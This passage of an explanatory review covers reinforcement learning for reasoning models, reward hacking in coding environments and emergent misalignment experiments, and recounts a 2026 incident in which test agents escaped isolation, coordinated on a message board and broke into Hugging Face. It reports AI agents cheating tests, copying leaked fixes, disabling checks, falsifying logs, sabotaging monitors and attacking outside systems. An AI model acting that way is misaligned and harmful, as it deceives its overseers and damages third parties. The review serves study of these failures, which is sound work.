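Researchers on the other side of the dispute argue that Yue and colleagues found a limit of the usual training method. Ordinary GRPO can't learn from problems beyond the model's reach, because every answer in a group scores zero when none is correct. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get round this. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the ones it could barely solve or not quite solve. They chose 20 of these, had the model imitate a teacher's solutions to them, and then continued with reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They did this three times.

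Across five models, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, compared with a fall of 0.5 points under ordinary reinforcement learning. By the pass@k test, these models gained new abilities.

The source of the abilities is less clear. The teacher's solutions brought in reasoning from outside, and Yue and colleagues had already found that imitation can expand the range of problems a model can solve. But there were only about 60 of these solutions, and they may have acted like the few cheating examples in the arithmetic puzzle, introducing behavior that reinforcement learning then made more common. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

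*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that training can build complex solutions the base model lacked by improving the simple steps that make them up. To see how this could work, suppose a problem takes ten steps in a row and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in ten billion attempts, which in practice means never. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will solve the whole problem about 35% of the time.

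The two sides therefore disagree partly about what counts as new. A base model gives almost every text a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce any solution. Yue and colleagues recognise this and restrict their claim to a practical number of attempts. Within that limit, the evidence suggests that ordinary training on verifiable rewards has mostly made models produce more often the solutions they could already find, at least in models of moderate size. Trial and error might still do more, particularly when the training problems are arranged so that the model can succeed at parts of a task before it attempts the whole.

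A new mathematical proof doesn't by itself show that reinforcement learning gave an AI system a new ability. If nobody had proved the result before, the system didn't copy the proof from its training text, but the base model and the number of attempts may have contributed as much as reinforcement learning. For example, DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from human proofs as well as its own, so its success came from the combination. To show that reinforcement learning supplied the missing ability, researchers would have to give the base model the same checker and number of attempts and find that it still failed.

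### How readable the reasoning is

R1's reasoning is much easier to read than R1-Zero's, partly because people rewrote the examples R1 learned from. R1 often writes "I", while R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. Guo and colleagues warn that this lively style mostly reflects their engineering choices rather than human-like intelligence, and may lead users to trust the model too much.

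Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found a regular structure in R1's reasoning. R1 states the problem, breaks it into parts and reaches a first solution, then goes back over the problem several times before answering. In many of these later rounds it re-examines ideas it has already considered, which the researchers call rumination. Each problem had a best length of reasoning, beyond which R1's accuracy fell. Very long reasoning sometimes turned into nonsense.

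Readable reasoning doesn't always require human examples in the last stage of training. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues trained a base model directly with reinforcement learning, and its reasoning typically opened with "Alright, I have this problem". The style can also differ greatly between models. Marjanović and colleagues found that Qwen3, from another Chinese developer, reasons much as R1 does, while OpenAI's gpt-oss reasons very differently. GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a compact shorthand of its own when it played the ARC-AGI-3 games. Some developers don't show the full reasoning, so outsiders can't judge how readable it is.

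Even clear reasoning may not explain a model's answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two failures. A model may write an argument that is easy to check but has no influence on its answer, or it may depend on reasoning too vague or incomplete for anyone else to check. To test for the second failure, the researchers gave the reasoning to another model and asked it to predict the answer. They conclude that rewarding correct answers is not enough to prevent either failure, and that developers who want reasoning people can rely on will have to train and test for it directly.

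## Language models trained on coding tests they could cheat

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero when its programs passed test cases, but that model could only write an answer. Newer coding models work as agents that open files, run commands and install software on a computer while they solve a task. The computer is part of the environment, so a model that can't write a correct program may find another way to make the tests pass.

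### How passing the tests becomes the reward

Developers build many training tasks from the public history of software projects. They choose a bug that programmers have already fixed, copy the project as it was before the fix, and give the model the bug report. The model edits the code, and a program then runs the tests. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

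*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi on training its models of that name, describes how the company checks such tasks. Some tests must fail before the original repair and pass after it, which shows that they detect the bug. Others must pass both times, so that they catch repairs that break something else. Xiaomi reruns the tests eight times to find any with unstable results. An agent then attempts the task four times, and a second agent judges each attempt against the task description. If the second agent judges a passing attempt to be wrong, the tests may be incomplete. If it judges a failing attempt to be right, the tests may require a detail missing from the description.

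These checks make it easier to identify correct code with the tests, but the model may not have written that code itself. The repaired version of the project is often public, and a model can pass even perfect tests by downloading it. The flaw is then in the environment, because it gives the model access to the answer.

A human prior wouldn't clearly rule out this copying either. A programmer at work who found the repair in a newer release would normally use it. Copying is a shortcut here only because the developers want the model to practise repairing code itself.

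### Copied repairs in MiMo-V2.6 and Maco-RL

Xiaomi gives examples from five projects. When asked to fix a fault in the testing tool pytest, the model installed a later release and read that release's source code. It downloaded the current version of a faulty file in one task, copied a project's entire latest version in another, and looked up the history of a bug report in a third. Before searching for newer releases of one package, it wrote in its reasoning, "The issue is likely fixed in later versions."

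Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report similar behaviour in *MACO-RL*, in models they trained at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei. Some of the answers were already on the computer, and the models recovered repairs from a project's stored history and copied finished code from leftover build folders and software caches. They did this during evaluation as well as training, so a high test score could partly reflect copying.

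The researchers measured the copying in CodeWorld, a set of tasks in which the model has to add a complete feature to a program. In one early run, the model copied code in 12.33% of all attempts and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. An attempt with copying was therefore about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one without it.

The difficulty of the tasks probably made the problem worse. In screening before training, a model failed all eight of its attempts at 83% of the CodeWorld tasks. When tasks are this hard, few attempts succeed, so copying can account for many of the successes that training reinforces.

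### Repairing the environment and the reward

Zhang and colleagues removed the leaks they had found, including build leftovers, spare copies of the source code, and the stored history that exposed repairs. They also restored the test files before scoring, so that a model couldn't improve its score by editing them.

Xiaomi made similar repairs, blocked network access to published solutions, and told the model not to retrieve them. It then had a separate "hack agent" search the environments for remaining shortcuts. The agent found many that had not appeared in training, and Xiaomi repeated the search and repairs until the agent could no longer cheat in any environment. Before reinforcement learning, Xiaomi had also trained the model on earlier cases of cheating in which it reconsidered its faulty reasoning and returned to the task.

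During training, a grading model examined groups of attempts, and Xiaomi set the reward to zero for any attempt that had demonstrably relied on a leaked answer. Xiaomi scored each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's own reward, before some further adjustments. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass, 2 of them by copying. Without the correction, the average is 0.25 and all four passing attempts score +0.75. Setting the copies' reward to zero lowers the average to 0.125, so the copies score −0.125, the same as the failures, and the other two passing attempts score +0.875.

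*MiMo-V2.6* reports that confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final training run, or fewer than about 500 of the roughly 25,000 attempts in each training step. The figure is encouraging, but it excludes any cheating the grader missed and doesn't show how much each safeguard contributed.

The correction makes any cheating that the grader misses slightly more rewarding. If the grader catches only one of the two copies in the example, the other scores +0.81 instead of +0.75. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes experiments in which this problem became severe. When the researchers penalised the cheats they could detect, the models learned to use undetectable ones at a high rate. Removing a leaked answer avoids this problem because the model can no longer copy it.

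Models can also learn some shortcuts without a leaked answer. Xiaomi trained a smaller model on coding tasks with and without its grader, which also ranks successful attempts by quality. Models trained without the grader increasingly hid errors, relaxed checks or changed settings just to pass the evaluation, while those trained with it tended to make smaller changes that stayed within the task.

Zhang and colleagues found that a grading model can also be too lenient on a set of office tasks. One attempt earned the full reward even though the system had rejected 90 malformed commands from the model. Two training steps later, every attempt contained such errors, and the reward soon collapsed. Penalising each error by 0.1 and setting shorter limits on each attempt did not prevent further collapses. The researchers then ended each attempt at its first malformed command and gave it zero reward,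 and training stayed stable for the remaining 100 steps.

### What else a model might learn from cheating

Two models may behave identically during training even though one has learned a shortcut and the other has learned to pursue reward in general. The first will use the shortcut where it recognises the opportunity, while the second will look for whatever earns reward, even in an unfamiliar task.

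OpenAI illustrates this kind of ambiguity with an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. In training, the two behaviours looked the same. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model's pursuit of what its grader rewards instead of what its designers intended.

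Cheating could also change a model's behaviour where misbehaving earns no reward. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects, such as suggesting that a bored user try random expired medicines, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of misconduct leads to broad misconduct.

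Evans and colleagues trained the model to imitate examples of bad code. Later researchers asked whether trial-and-error learning on coding tests could have the same effect when nobody intended to teach misconduct.

### Anthropic's first experiment and an independent replication

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, found in November 2025 that it could. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. MacDiarmid's team told a model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through invented documents added to its training. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on Anthropic's own coding tasks, where the cheats worked.

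The model could cheat in three ways. It could end the program with the exit code for success before the tests had checked anything, return an object that compares as equal to any answer, or alter the testing software so that it reported a pass.

Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved on unrelated tests. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid being caught. After further training on human feedback, the model behaved well in ordinary conversation but still misbehaved when programming.

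Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download, using two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. They chose programming problems so hard that a much stronger model solved only about 5% of them. In one version, they first trained the models on about 70,000 documents describing the cheats. The Olmo models then learned to cheat, but the GPT-OSS models did not.

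The researchers gave the models six tests of misconduct. These are the results for the Olmo models that had learned about the cheats from documents:

| Model and run | Average misconduct over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

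The averages depend heavily on the test in which the model could frame a colleague. Without that test, the first run's average would be about 2.4% instead of 12.8%. Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models on the same problems with the cheats disabled. Olmo 32B behaved significantly worse than its comparison model. The difference was less clear for Olmo 7B, because its comparison model had also become slightly worse.

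The replication found some serious misconduct, but not the consistent pattern Anthropic had reported. The KL penalty also had an unexpected effect. Models trained with it learned to cheat while writing reasoning that described an honest attempt. Models trained without it discussed the cheat openly in their reasoning and showed more misconduct beyond the cheating itself.

### A model that behaved worse when a grader was present

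In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (August 2026), Qi and colleagues at Anthropic describe training a model on 80 environments chosen because it could cheat in them. The training led to misconduct far beyond the training tasks. The researchers also looked for reasoning about grading and the desire for a high score, and found one form of it, which they call grader sycophancy, in 27% of attempts.

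According to Astral Codex Ten, this model behaved no worse than ordinary Claude Opus on tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and resisted attempts to persuade it to escape to the internet. But it would help with the plot or escape if the researchers told it that it would receive a grade and made the grader clearly visible.

On this account, the misconduct spread to new subjects but still depended on the prospect of reward. The insecure-code model, by contrast, gave harmful advice even when nothing in the question suggested a score. Misconduct that depends on reward is still a serious problem because an ordinary request can look like a graded task. For example, a deployed agent may come across test files, score reports or instructions that mention an evaluation.

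Qi and colleagues call their model a "reward-on-the-episode seeker". *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* avoids such terms for its own results because they describe what a model represents internally, and the study observed only behaviour. Qi and colleagues' model does behave differently when a grader is visible, which is stronger evidence of reward-seeking than cheating alone. But the model could instead have learned many habits that signs of grading trigger.

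### Frequent cheating without wider misconduct

Another 2026 study found that the models' character changed much less. Its researchers trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b on varied coding environments that allowed cheating. They did not teach the models about the cheats first, and they used no KL penalty.

Both models learned to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. In one environment, the researchers had made many tests impossible to overwrite and expected that evading them would take careful reasoning. Instead, the model made the tests irrelevant by replacing the program that runs typed commands with a dummy that always reported success.

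The models also cheated more in environments they had never seen. But their scores on Anthropic's six tests of misconduct stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, as it had before the training. The models showed essentially no misconduct in tests without a reward that they could see or guess.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a smaller model, GPT-OSS 20b, on some of the same environments. They measured cheating on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that no honest solution can pass. The cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, while the most serious kinds of wider misconduct stayed near zero.

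The model did change in milder ways. It took harmful actions slightly more often when tested as an agent. One version that had first learned a set of rules also lied more, but so did models trained on ordinary bug repairs that were not designed to allow cheating, so the increase may come from training on code in general.

| Experiment | Models | How they met the cheats | Wider misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
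| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Claude | Documents or instructions, then training | Sabotage and deception on unrelated tests |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Documents, instructions or both, then training | Some, but uneven across models and tests |
| Qi and colleagues | Claude Opus | Training on 80 environments that allowed cheating | Reportedly only when a grader was in view |
| The Kimi and GPT-OSS study | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120b | Discovery during training | Essentially none |
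| Khursheed and colleagues | GPT-OSS 20b | Discovery during training | Serious kinds near zero, with slight increases in some others |

### Why the experiments disagree

Teaching a model about the cheats beforehand may lead it to associate cheating with misconduct in general. A model that reads thousands of documents about reward hacking could come to treat it as a character trait, whereas one that discovers a trick by itself may learn only the trick. Golechha and colleagues found some support for this when the documents made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120b behave worse before either had been rewarded for cheating, although MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen no such effect in Claude. Some wider misconduct also appeared when the researchers described the cheats only in the instructions, so the documents aren't necessary.

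Those instructions may also matter because they made every cheat an act of disobedience. Golechha and colleagues told the models about the cheats and asked them not to use them. The Decoder reports that strict prohibitions made Anthropic's model more likely to sabotage and lie. When a model cheats despite such instructions, training may reward it for ignoring people's wishes as well as for passing the tests.

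The Kimi and GPT-OSS study tested this by adding a severe prohibition partway through training. The model briefly cheated less, then returned to cheating without mentioning the prohibition, and its wider behavior hardly changed. This counts against disobedience as a sufficient explanation, but the test was limited because the model had already learned to cheat and the prohibition was in place for only about 50 training steps. A prohibition from the start might have had a different effect.

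The results also seem to depend on the model. GPT-OSS showed little serious misconduct in the Kimi study and in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment. In the replication, GPT-OSS 120b behaved significantly better after training that combined documents with instructions. The smaller GPT-OSS 20b was less consistent, and disrupted a monitor in 18% of cases after one run. OpenAI had already trained both models to behave as assistants, while Golechha and colleagues started from earlier versions of Olmo. This previous training, rather than the model family, may explain the difference.

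However, both GPT-OSS and Kimi developed emergent misalignment when the researchers had them imitate examples of misconduct. A model may therefore learn different things from imitating examples that someone else wrote than from reinforcing its own behaviour.

EleutherAI also found a difference between model families, in this case in how readily cheating spreads to new problems. After finding that reinforcement learning produced little cheating, EleutherAI trained models to imitate 371 examples of 13 types of cheat, then tested them on 13 other types. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20b were similarly able to find cheats when asked to look for them, each finding about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

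EleutherAI also found that many apparent cheats were genuine attempts with bugs that weak tests missed. A study that counts every incorrect program that passes as cheating can therefore overstate how much a model has learned to cheat.

The studies disagree about wider conduct partly because they used different tests. If misconduct depends on a visible grader, as it reportedly did in Qi and colleagues' model, tests without one will miss it. Their result partly agrees with the Kimi study, in which the Kimi and GPT-OSS models also sought reward more often than before. But the Kimi study used the same six tests as MacDiarmid and colleagues, so different tests can't fully explain why those two studies disagree.

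The most likely explanations are the starting model and how it learned about the cheats. The studies changed several conditions at once, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. A better study would train one model on the same tasks with and without the documents, and with each version of the instructions.

### A collection of tricks or a pursuit of reward

The researchers who trained Kimi and GPT-OSS concluded that their models had learned a collection of tricks and a slight preference for using them. The models did much better on some tests and hardly better on others, whereas a model that pursued reward in general should have improved wherever it could cheat. They also often stopped after the first trick they tried.

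One test put the model in a maze and left the file that computed its reward where the model could find it. The model rarely read the file, but when it did, it exploited the reward successfully. The researchers caution that their training may have been too short or too narrow to produce a stronger tendency to look for such exploits, and that current models may not generalise well enough to acquire one.

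*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses a more direct test and reaches a somewhat different result. It changes what a model believes about the grader's preferences, measures how far the model's behaviour follows, and compares this with the influence of other authorities, such as the user. Averaged over four kinds of coding test, versions of GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 trained to cheat generally favoured the grader more than the original models did.

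The two findings are compatible if cheating gives the model a weak preference for reward that it doesn't pursue very persistently. Both come mostly from coding tasks, so they show less about whether a model would seek reward in other work.

### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

If a model behaves worse in other situations because it learns to think of itself as a cheat, developers might prevent this by telling it during training that it may use the shortcut, so that taking the shortcut no longer counts as cheating. This method is called inoculation prompting, and the developers remove the permission after training.

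*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a range of such instructions. The most permissive is a request to cheat in order to help test the environments, and it includes the sentence "Reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case." Another makes passing the grading script the only goal. The strictest includes the warning "Only dangerously misaligned AIs would ever use egregious reward hacks like these." Whether a model disobeys by cheating therefore depends on which instruction it was given.

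Research on insecure code suggests why permission could help. Astral Codex Ten notes that a model could provide insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned when a user requested it for a cybersecurity class. The code was just as insecure, but writing it did not imply an intention to harm anyone.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced the wider misconduct even though the model still learned to cheat. Inoculation is therefore useful when developers can't close every loophole, but it doesn't help users who receive programs that only appear to work. It also weakens the model's tendency to avoid cheating during training, so the model may learn the shortcuts sooner.

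The main objection to inoculation is that it may hide misconduct instead of preventing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that after common interventions, models can still show emergent misalignment when the context contains certain triggers. A model might learn to behave well by default but badly whenever a prompt resembles the training instructions. If one request in 1,000 contained such a trigger, a test of 200 requests would have an 82% chance of containing none, in which case the model would look safe.

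The permission may also need to be present while the model cheats. Khursheed and colleagues cite work by Jose and Stastny, who instead trained models on documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. This did not prevent emergent misalignment once the models had learned to cheat.

### Teaching the rules before the training

Developers can instead teach a model that cheating is wrong before it has a chance to cheat. Khursheed and colleagues did this with a set of written rules, including one never to game an evaluation. They trained GPT-OSS 20b on documents about the rules, then on examples of following them, and finally with reinforcement learning, using a language model as the judge.

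After further training in the environments that allowed cheating, these models still learned to cheat on coding tasks. Continuing to reward them for following the rules in conversation made no difference. The rules had a lasting effect only on tasks unlike those in training, such as writing a thank-you note that earns points for words like "grateful". On those tasks, the models cheated about half as often as the version without rules.

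In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the model without rules gave harmful answers to 82% of the requests, compared with 60% for the models with rules. By step 120, the rates were similar. But the models with rules preceded 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The model without rules did this for 34% of its harmful answers.

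Learning the rules had therefore taught the models to justify breaking them. A monitor could at least look for those justifications. But in the coding experiment, on one set of tasks, three language models acting as monitors caught fewer of the cheats by models with rules than by the model without rules. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that the models with rules tended to cheat on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

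## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents under test

The coding models in these experiments cheated inside their own test environments. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

Two detailed reports appeared on 26 August. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI describes the attack, its own response and what it found when it reviewed the models' training. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on what the agents did and why. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

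### The test and the attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. Each task names one vulnerability in a program, which the agent must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. The agents were told that any other method would fail. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure everything the models could do.

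Many of the tasks had no legitimate solution. The benchmark's creators estimate that the named vulnerability can't be exploited in 30% to 40% of them, and OpenAI found 198 tasks that no model had ever solved.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI never intended to release this model. Most or all of the other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

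| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave notes for each other in a shared software service, and some reach the internet |
| 26–27 June | Agents take control of the service. A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity brings the service down. OpenAI rebuilds it and restarts the tests |
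| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the last day |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to the connection with Hugging Face, and it stops the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
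| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no contact with each other. About 1,200 of them used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

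Hugging Face publicly reported an attack by an autonomous AI agent without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI found out only because agents had gone on to break into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board, or did not grasp its importance, when they restarted the tests.

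### What the agents were looking for

The agents took less than four hours to work out how to cheat by calculating the correct flag for any task, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. They could have submitted the flags and received full marks, because OpenAI had not included a check on how each flag was obtained. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check this.

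Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to defeat a safeguard that did not exist. They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, interfere with the grading and falsify records of their own actions. Some reasoned that Hugging Face might hold records of earlier ExploitGym attempts, which could show how the scorer worked.

Published accounts differ on the agents' motive. METR writes that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer rather than stealing answer keys". OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were "looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets".

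METR's figures are consistent with both descriptions. It examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 had expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. Many agents had already concluded that their task was impossible. If they were right, there was no real solution to steal, and a false one would have to get past the scorer.

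These percentages are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did the classification, and the investigators did not have time to check it carefully. They found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. An agent's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its behaviour.

The agents shared the human assumption that a test of one program gives no permission to attack another company. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent refused to take part, and another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's servers but kept using stolen access. These agents often described the limit correctly and then ignored it, whereas the surfing seekers had no way to know that their designers considered the trick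 a mistake.

Wanting a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did either. Many shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some risked or ended their own attempts so that they could gather information for the others. Several of these believed that seeing the calculated flag had already disqualified them, so they had little to lose. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

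The two reports also seem to differ on whether the attempts to falsify records succeeded. METR found fake entries in about 7% of the transcripts it received, all of them small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. METR and OpenAI may be referring to different logs.

### The case that training caused it

After the attack, OpenAI searched the reasoning that its models had written during training and found that reinforcement learning had rewarded similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It gained access to the hidden original, copied it exactly and earned the reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice website that offered no way to set the time. It took control of the computer and changed the time directly, which also earned reward.

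Cheating became more common during the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, attempts to explore and exploit the surrounding computer system also became more common. Training had also rewarded agents for cooperating through an official messaging tool, and agents without the tool rarely, but sometimes, improvised a channel. In one run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed about the same, but more serious ones, such as those passing data to other agents, rose sharply. The research model had trained while the first message board existed.

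So the model had practised most parts of the attack, and been rewarded for them, before the test began. That makes training a likely cause, but a rising rate doesn't show that the attack depended on that training. To test this, OpenAI would need to train the same model without rewarding these behaviours and see whether it still attacked in the same test. OpenAI reports no such comparison.

No one outside OpenAI has confirmed the evidence about training either. OpenAI and METR agreed that the investigation would not cover how the behaviour arose. The Decoder reports that METR had called for investigations to cover this, including whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs.

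### Other contributors

The reports point to several causes besides the rewards in training:

| Contributor | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board |
| Long attempts | Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join the board |
| Reduced safeguards | In early experiments, the instructions and software from OpenAI's products made models over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task |
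| Faulty isolation | Agents in separate environments could see each other's activity in a shared service |
| Messages between agents | The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one posted a working method |

The first row implies that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one. This fits the earlier evidence that shortcuts spread fastest where honest attempts fail, although the agents here were not being trained and chose the shortcut during a single attempt.

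The experiments with product instructions come closest to isolating one cause, because they change the model's surroundings but not its training. They suggest that training did not make the attack inevitable. But a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when tens of thousands of agents run at once, because an agent that finds a way out can share it with the others.

The messages probably mattered, but the jump to 90% doesn't measure how much, because most agents found the board while already looking for a way to cheat and so were more likely than a typical agent to join an attack. The messages also gave agents working tools. METR judges that the agents together reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably have missed alone.

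OpenAI calls the incident "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination may have been rare, but OpenAI's report describes earlier cases of improvised messages and unauthorised internet access in May, during training on ordinary tasks such as completing a spreadsheet. None of the reports establishes how much each cause contributed, or whether removing any one of them would have prevented the attack. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have caused more serious harm in other circumstances.

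### How shortcuts spread between agents

Experiments can separate the effect of messages from the effect of an agent's existing search for a cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The agents could report the fault, but their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Agents in teams could also read their teammates' earlier programs, marked as accepted or rejected.

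| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No team | 7% |
| A team record with nothing in it yet | 33% |
| Only honest programs | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat that the record had accepted, with a note that an audit reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |

The 33% figure should be interpreted with caution because, although these agents had no example to copy, their instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Telling agents how the check worked was apparently enough to start the cheating. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when he removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did.

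In experiments that changed only the label, most agents copied a cheat marked as rejected. The rate was lower, at 34%, when a live reviewer rejected the cheat. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and that rejection removes this permission but the program still shows them a method that works.

Vaid's agents were copying an example in the conversation, much as a language model follows any pattern in its instructions. They were not learning from reward, because they all used released models whose weights stayed fixed. The effect mostly lasted only as long as the conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so the habit carries over into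 later conversations.

The two processes can work together. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, researchers at Meta and Duke University used reinforcement learning to produce small models that cheated. They then showed these models' programs to other models, without changing the other models' weights. After seeing ten programs from a model that cheated through a test settings file, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its own programs, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%.

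How often Claude Opus 4.7 cheated depended on the form of the cheat it saw. It cheated only 19% of the time after seeing programs that stopped before the tests could fail. The researchers suggest that a settings file looks like a normal part of a project, whereas a sudden stop looks unrelated to the task. On hard problems, some models kept copying cheats from one another even after the model that introduced them was gone. In one such chain, the justifications in the code became more frequent and more persuasive.

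Another experiment, in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), found a much weaker effect. The researchers put 1,260 agents into teams and gave each a programming task with a faulty test. A scripted teammate then either admitted to cheating and said everyone did it, reported the fault honestly, or said nothing. Cheating rates were 66.2% with the cheating teammate, 55.7% with the honest one and 62.9% with the silent one.

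Cheating was already common in these teams, which left less room for an increase, and the teammate affected only models whose behaviour was not already settled. Each agent also had a different task, so it heard about a method but saw no code it could copy. Vaid's agents saw working code for the same problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had working code, which made their situation more like that of Vaid's agents in that respect.

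Models also differed greatly in both sets of experiments that showed them code. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In the Meta and Duke experiments, the older Claude Opus 4.7 was among the models most likely to copy, along with two of Google's Gemini models. How susceptible a model is therefore seems to depend on the model and the cheat rather than on who developed the model.

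### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says it is making more use of reward models that identify and discourage unsafe behaviour during reinforcement learning. It is also training models to be more honest about what they did, to avoid exploiting graders and to resist messages that arrive through unverified channels. It is adding more material to earlier stages of training about unauthorised access and harm to outsiders. Its staff will have predefined thresholds for intervening when a training run produces misbehaviour.

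The company has also extended its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It has also tightened the isolation of its test environments.

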